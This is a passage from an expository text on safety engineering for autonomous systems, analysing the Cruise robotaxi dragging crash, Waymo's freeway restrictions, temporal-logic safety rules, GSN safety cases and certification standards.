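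The figure of 20 feet covers only the second movement. If the car braked steadily after the impact, it had already travelled about 24 feet before its first stop. In the second movement, the car's speed peaked at 7.7 mph, but it must have moved much more slowly for most of the seven seconds. A car that sped up steadily to 7.7 mph and then slowed steadily over that time would cover 39 feet.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

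Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. Stopping within 21.5 feet from the car's speed at that moment requires an average deceleration of at least 0.53 g. The car averaged 0.44 g after the impact but peaked at 1.17 g, so the calculation is plausible.

That deadline was also the moment she landed in the lane. Koopman says the car had time to avoid her if it responded immediately to her presence there, but this would have left no time to detect her and decide what to do. In practice, the software had to react to an earlier event. The deadline came about 0.4 seconds after she separated from the Nissan and 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her.

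Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, since it allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake. Koopman objects to switching between human and computer standards, because companies promote driverless cars partly on their faster reactions.

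From −4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's own path, not whether they would hit each other. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating by 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which it did because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Slowing down would have left more margin for unexpected events.

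### How the software misread the impact

The software kept losing and regaining track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car struck her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

After an impact, the collision detection system chose a response based on the type of object, the part of the car it had hit and the likely severity. It inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system therefore classified the collision as a side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over, instead of an emergency stop, in which it stays put.

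The car would not have moved without a second error. It had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore moved the car to find an acceptable place to stop.

These findings allow a limited test of what would have prevented the dragging:

- If the system had recognised a frontal impact, it would have chosen the emergency stop, and the car would have stayed still.
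- If the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still despite the first error, because it was already in the right lane. The same error in an inner lane would still have made it move.
- If the software had kept classifying her as a pedestrian but had still misjudged her position, nothing would have changed. The system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person when it chose a response.

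None of these corrections would have prevented the impact or stopped the front wheel from running over her.

### The pull-over rule as a formula

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map, the components did what their designers had intended, which makes the specification worth examining. A simplified version of the rule for side impacts is

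G (collision → F (stopped ∧ outer_lane))

The formula means that after every collision, the car eventually stops in the outermost lane. The Cruise car satisfied this at 1.78 seconds. Nothing it did afterwards, including dragging someone, could make the formula false for that collision, because the formula does not mention people.

According to the car's map, however, it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Quinn Emanuel reports that the software could have kept the car moving for up to 100 feet in search of one. The car stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body was interfering with a wheel, and a check for faulty vehicle behaviour detected the difference in wheel speeds. If the car had followed the rule to completion, her injuries could have been worse.

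An obvious replacement would be

G (person_under → ¬moving)

This has the same problem as the gauge robot's first rule. The wheel ran over the pedestrian at 0.23 seconds, and no car could have stopped instantly. The software also never determined that a person was under the car, so a monitor that used its output would not have raised an alarm.

A better rule starts when the car first comes to rest after a collision:

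G (crash_stop → (¬moving W clear))

Here "crash_stop" is true at that first moment of rest, and "clear" means that someone or something has confirmed that nobody is under the car or touching it. The car may not move until "clear" becomes true. The actual run violates this rule at 1.83 seconds.

The car had already detected the collision and could measure its own speed, so even without data on the pedestrian's location, a monitor could have blocked the command to set off. To leave, the car would have needed evidence that the space underneath it was empty, but its laser scanners had blind areas there. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A camera or pressure sensor under the car might have helped, as might a remote operator or a person at the scene.

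Using W instead of U means the car stays where it is if nobody can confirm that it is clear. However, a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Driverless cars stranded in San Francisco had already drawn public criticism, which Koopman suggests may have encouraged Cruise to move them quickly. The rule would also need exceptions for places such as railway crossings, where staying still could be more dangerous.

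### Remote staff who connected too late

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was pulling over. According to Cruise's later interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm this.

Cruise employees prepared an explanation for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They wrote in their notes that remote staff had described the collision as minor, so pulling over was a permissible response. But the car set off before the remote staff connected, so their description cannot explain why it moved.

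Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car still. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor and raised the rating about two hours later. It did not interview the remote staff until 10 October.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision before moving. A good connection is of little use if the software can make the critical decision before anyone looks at the video. But waiting would not help if the remote staff saw only a short clip of the impact and assumed the pedestrian had fallen clear.

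### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and wait for questions, and did not mention the dragging themselves. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

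The first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Cruise staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, after the company's leaders knew it had moved again. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, but its lawyers did not interview the regulators.

This failure did not injure the pedestrian, but it could have affected other people. Every car with the same software could respond to a similar collision in the same way, so regulators needed to know about the second movement to judge whether the rest of the fleet was safe.

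California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

### The recall and later changes

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software on 950 cars. Cruise said that an updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The report does not give the new decision rule, so it does not show whether the car would also stay still after other kinds of misread collision.

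The recall also did not address the car's behaviour before the crash. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower, so the one crash is weak evidence for the higher rate.

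Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, as well as a lawyer, approve every crash report. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024).

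California has since updated its rules for driverless cars. Sierra Daily News reports that they include new standards for remote staff and broader data reporting, and let local emergency officials close an area to these cars during an incident.

### Safety engineering for the time after a crash

A hazard analysis could have treated the period after a collision as a separate phase of driving. The analyst would then ask when pulling over could cause harm, and one answer is when someone is under the car. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the sequence that led to this crash, in which a Nissan threw someone into the next lane, an "insane hypothetical". But an analyst could have identified the hazard without imagining that sequence, because a cyclist who falls in front of the car could also end up under it.

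Safety engineers can also limit where and how a machine operates while its developers investigate a problem. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Cruise needed another three weeks to estimate how often the flaw might recur, so nobody could have known the risk when the executives decided. Cruise could have imposed a narrower limit by disabling automatic pull-overs after collisions, though more cars would then have blocked traffic.

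Cruise had a written plan for responding to serious incidents, but at least one employee said the team abandoned it because it required too much manual work. Koopman recommends regular practice, scripted handovers from remote staff to the incident team, and procedures for preserving evidence. He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have slowed the car when the pedestrian became trapped in traffic, and would almost certainly have noticed the impact.

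Finally, developers can learn from the fleet's records. After the crash, Cruise searched its driving data for similar situations and ran extensive simulations. It could have used the same methods earlier to test the pull-over rule, particularly in cases where the collision system's estimate of the impact location was uncertain.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions and crash record

In November 2026 California restricted Waymo, another driverless taxi company. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo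 then paused driverless freeway rides in every market but kept operating on other streets.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. The DMV said that earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem. Before it lifts the restriction, it wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

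Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The mileages Waymo lists by city total 271 million through June 2026. An independent study found 68 per cent fewer crashes over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

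These figures measure how often people get hurt when the whole system drives in real traffic, which none of the proofs in the earlier cases could establish. They include the effects of missed pedestrians, worn brakes, map errors and other drivers' behaviour, whether or not an engineer thought to model them. They also count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Cars with a low average crash rate can still have a dangerous flaw. If a flaw in Waymo's cars caused one serious collision every 100 million miles, the lower rate in Cruise's estimate, it would account for about three of those 185 crashes. Fixing it would hardly change the 82 per cent figure. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, but its figures imply only about three such crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

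Regulators can also learn little about the construction zones from the crash statistics. According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, the human comparison figures cover surface streets, not freeways. A car that drives through a closure without hitting anything also adds no crash to the total, however close it came to the workers.

A proof can cover rare situations before they occur. An engineer could prove that the planner never lets the car move after a crash until "clear" is true, for every combination of speed, lane and impact in the model. Testing that behaviour often enough on the road might take a fleet hundreds of millions of miles, and a software update could make the old data less relevant. A similar proof could show that the planner never enters a lane that the car has identified as closed, but it would not have kept the three Waymo cars out of the closure if they had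 failed to identify it.

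## Putting proofs into a safety case

Developers use a safety case to combine proofs with other evidence, such as sensor tests, and to show which claim each item supports. Many engineers diagram this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s.

### A safety case for the gauge robot

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, publishes the definition of the notation. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes these elements:

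- A goal is a claim, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person".
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the goals below it, for example by considering each hazard in turn.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report or a model checker's output.
- Context is information needed to interpret a goal, such as where the robot will work.
- An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.

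Someone who draws several goals supporting a higher one in GSN is claiming that together they are enough to establish it. The reader has to judge whether they are, because an argument drawn in GSN can still be wrong.

For the gauge robot, the context of the top goal is a single robot travelling at up to 0.7 metres per second in the corridor between its dock and the gauge. The strategy is to consider each hazard in turn, on the assumption that the hazard analysis found them all. For collisions, the argument covers events from when a person enters the corridor until the robot stops. The only evidence so far is the model-checking result for the repaired five-state design.

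| Goal | Does the result support it directly? | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| G1. The robot is acceptably safe for this job | No | All the goals below, and a complete list of hazards |
| G2. The risk of the robot hitting someone is tolerable | No | G3, G4 and G7 |
| G3. The scanner registers anyone who enters, early enough | No | Measurements in the corridor |
| G4. The program orders a stop whenever the scanner registers a person | No | G5 and G6 |
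| G5. In the model, the robot never moves while a person is registered | Yes | None |
| G6. The program behaves like the model | No | Code review, tests or a further proof |
| G7. Once ordered to stop, the robot does so before reaching the person | No | Brake tests |
| G8. The spare battery stays on its deck during braking | No | A load test on the latch |
| G9. A stopped robot does not block an evacuation | No | A recovery procedure and a drill |

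The result directly supports one of the nine goals. It also contributes to G4, G2 and G1, but only if the other goals beneath them are true.

### Evidence generated from RoboChart models

Engineers usually run a model checker separately and then cite its report in the safety case. If the software changes, they have to remember to repeat the check and replace the report. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of this work for robots modelled in RoboChart, a language of state machines with a precise mathematical meaning. Their method has four steps:

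1. An engineer rewrites each requirement by hand, using a fixed English template such as "When … occurs, … shall also be seen".
2. A program turns the completed template into a formal assertion.
3. Another program translates the RoboChart model for a suitable tool, which checks the assertion. FDR checks sequences of events and deadlines, PRISM calculates probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle handles some models that are too large or complex for FDR.
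4. A third program attaches the result to the right goal in the safety case and removes the old one. If the check failed, the safety case records the failure.

One of Yan and colleagues' four examples is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. It chooses at random between staying where it is and moving to a neighbouring office. Its battery starts with 20 units of charge and each move uses one. The top goal is that the robot delivers the mail to its destination. A flat battery could prevent this, so they derived three requirements about running out of power or getting stuck and assigned them to PRISM. For the first, PRISM checked a model with 643,972 states and took about 42 seconds per office.

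| Requirement | Why the robot could meet it and still fail to deliver |
|---|---|
| At each office, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5 | A robot with a probability of 1/8 at each of the eight offices would always run out somewhere |
| The average number of moves before running out of power is greater than 8 | With 20 units and one unit per move, the battery always lasts at least 20 moves |
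| In at least one possible run, the robot never gets stuck | It could get stuck in all the others |

None of the requirements mentions mail. The method guarantees that every formal requirement has a result, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a complete safety case also depends on choosing adequate requirements.

The templates can also be weaker than their English wording. For example, a painting robot uses high voltage to charge its paint. If the 24-volt supply fails, the robot's controller must set the target voltage to zero, because a spark could ignite paint in the air. FDR checks this requirement by looking for forbidden sequences of events. A controller that froze when the supply failed would pass without setting the voltage to zero, because it would never produce a forbidden event. The method's deadline template would catch this fault because it treats the passing of time as an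 event. A separate deadlock check could also catch it, but the painting robot's requirements include neither.

The automated steps for generating assertions and attaching results take less than a second. An engineer spends 5 to 10 minutes filling in a template, and the automation then saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the safety case. On these figures, the first check may save no time, and the main benefit comes when the model changes and engineers have to repeat the checks. The evaluation covered only 12 assertions, and the largest model had 25 states before translation.

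### Updating the argument for a nuclear inspection robot

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) want a safety case to stay current throughout a robot's working life. Their example robot, a Scout Mini like the one used for Safe-ROS, visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A supervising program, the safety wrapper, has three modes. In patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. A warning-level reading triggers caution mode, which slows the robot down. If a reading is critical, the wrapper switches to emergency mode, and the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

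They modelled the robot in RoboChart and used FDR to check, for instance, that the wrapper cannot deadlock. They also wrote a PRISM model with assumed probabilities. Each move has a 1 per cent chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone and, if it does not, a 2 per cent chance of a critical radiation reading. A plugin then connects PRISM to the safety case:

1. An engineer edits and saves the file of properties.
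2. The plugin runs PRISM and extracts each result.
3. It creates a top goal stating that the robot satisfies the properties, with one goal below it for each property.
4. It attaches the formula to each of these goals as context and the PRISM result as the solution.

Engineers still manually link the FDR results and label the goals that need monitoring once the robot is in use. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how monitors could reopen a goal when an assumption fails, and how developers could find the goals affected by a software update, but they leave building these parts for future work.

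The plugin responds to changes in the property file but not to changes in the model. If new data raised the chance of entering a forbidden zone from 1 to 3 per cent per move, the chance per mission would rise from about 4 to about 11 per cent. But the safety case would show the old figure until somebody saved the property file again.

Automatic updates also cannot ensure that a formula means what its description says. The published model includes this property, where "rad = 2" is a critical reading and "sw = 2" is emergency mode:

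P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 ∧ sw = 2)]

The description reads that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. But the formula requires every mission to encounter critical radiation, which happens in fewer than 8 per cent of missions in the model. The property therefore fails however well the wrapper works. A formula closer to the description would be

P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 2 → F sw = 2)]

The published model also violates this property, for a more important reason. Nothing in the model forces the wrapper to act before the robot moves again. After a critical reading in patrol or caution mode, the robot is as likely to drive on to the next point as the wrapper is to stop it. If the next reading is normal, the wrapper may never respond to the critical one. This may be a mistake in an illustrative model rather than a fault in the robot's software, but an engineer would have to find out which before citing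 the result.

### Why certainty does not reach the top goal

For the gauge robot, let G be the claim that the program orders a stop whenever the scanner registers a person (G4), and let A be the assumption that the program behaves like the model (G6). The probability of G is then

P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | ¬A) × (1 − P(A))

The model-checking result means that P(G | A) is 1. It gives no information about P(A), or about what the program does if it differs from the model. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that the program matches the model, they can be at least 95 per cent confident in G, but the proof gives them no reason to be more confident than that.

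The claim about collisions (G2) also depends on the scanner and the brakes. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident in the scanner, 98 per cent confident in the brakes and 95 per cent confident in the program. Their doubts of 10, 2 and 5 per cent add up to 17 per cent, so they can be at least 83 per cent confident in all three together. They can't be more than 90 per cent confident in all three, because they are only 90 per cent confident in the scanner. Better measurements of the scanner could change these figures, but a more general theorem about the model would not.

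These percentages measure confidence in a claim, not how often accidents happen. For example, a team could be 99 per cent confident that a robot injures someone once a year.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes a way to calculate how confidence in the lowest claims affects confidence in the main claim. The initial figures are often expert judgements, and a calculation can make them look more precise than they are. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires a separate claim that justifies the calculation method. The assumption that the hazard analysis found every hazard is especially hard to quantify, because the engineers would have to estimate how likely they are to have overlooked one.

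### The dispute over confirmation bias

Supporters of safety cases say that writing out an argument makes it easier to challenge. According to SCSC, a clear diagram helps developers, assessors and certifiers understand an argument and can improve the debate about it. For example, the mail robot's three requirements appear directly below the goal of delivering the mail, so a reader can quickly see that none of them concerns delivery.

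Critics reply that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The British military aircraft Nimrod is a well-known example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on the safety case.

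Some advocates of safety cases accept this criticism. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call confirmation bias "a natural concern", since the people who write a safety case have the job of arguing in favour of the system. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually arrive late in the process. They also recommend two measures that writers can use from the start. The first is to record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. The second is to write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top goal.

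A counter-case for the gauge robot would argue that the robot will injure someone. An engineer making that argument would have a reason to look for hazards the corridor model leaves out, such as the loose battery.

The Nimrod safety case failed badly, but that one failure does not show that safety cases fail more often than checklists or other methods. The remedies also have limits. If the same team writes both the case and the counter-case, it may overlook the same hazard in both. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against excessive caution, which can fill a safety case with unnecessary evidence or lead assessors to reject a good system.

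Formal verification can worsen confirmation bias if readers mistake a proof about a model for a proof about the robot. It can also reduce this bias, because a model checker can return a counterexample its user did not want to find, but only for the properties somebody chose to check.

### What regulators and standards accept as evidence

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations, which they describe as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Standards explain how to demonstrate compliance, but most of those they reviewed cover autonomy only briefly or not at all. Fisher and colleagues also say engineers cannot yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

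The framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, which developers and regulators can assess in different ways. The lowest layer handles immediate reactions, the middle follows explicit rules, and the highest applies general principles when the rules do not settle what to do. For the gauge robot, braking belongs to the lowest layer and the ban on moving near people belongs to the middle. Deciding whether to break that ban to clear an escape route would belong to the highest. Model checking suits the middle layer best because engineers can write that layer's rules as formulas.

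Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier may need to know both what a system did and why. For example, a car may speed because it has stored the wrong speed limit or because it has decided that speeding will prevent a crash. A model checker for agents, such as AJPF, can help to identify the reason.

Aviation has some of the clearest rules on formal proof. In Advisory Circular 20-115D (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises the software standard DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, as an acceptable way to show compliance. Under DO-333, developers can use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. They must justify every assumption behind the analysis and still run tests on the aircraft's computer.

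Nuclear regulators have been less specific. The Canadian, British and US regulators published joint principles on artificial intelligence in 2024. Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise them as calling for assurance in proportion to a system's autonomy and the consequences of failure, modular design, oversight throughout the system's life, and documentation that developers keep up to date. Formal proof is not among these expectations, though it can help to meet some of them. Modular design also makes proof easier, because the safety wrapper can be verified as a separate module.

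Robot developers may also have to consider several more general documents:

- **IEEE 7009-2024** concerns mechanisms that let autonomous systems fail safely. IEEE (2024) describes it as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developers, users and regulators. Wallace, in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, calls it a "requirement-based framework"; he chairs the group that wrote it. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* also lists procedures for testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, which IEEE's own summary does not mention. A proof could show that the gauge robot's program orders a stop after every modelled fault, but not that the place where it stops is safe.
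- **UL 4600**, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case. It does not prescribe a particular verification method, so developers can use a proof as evidence if they justify its relevance.
- **ISO 10218:2025** sets safety requirements for industrial robots and their installation. It grades safety functions partly by how likely their hardware is to fail dangerously in an hour of operation, which a proof about software cannot establish. The standard covers robots with arms, so the gauge robot falls outside it.
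- **The EU Machinery Regulation**, Regulation 2023/1230, requires manufacturers to assess risks and compile technical documentation. Its text, as corrected in 2023, sets 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies. Certain safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour need an independent assessment. The regulation does not require formal proof.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a more specific IEEE guide to verifying autonomous systems, P2817, was nearing completion after six years. The guide will cover recommended practices and unsolved problems for every stage of a system's life.

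Many autonomous systems never go through certification. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), about ten of 41 survey respondents (24 per cent) said that their system had done so. They named NASA standards, a security configuration guide and an internal standard. A company that checked its own robot against an internal standard would not meet Fisher and colleagues' definition of certification, because no independent body made the decision.
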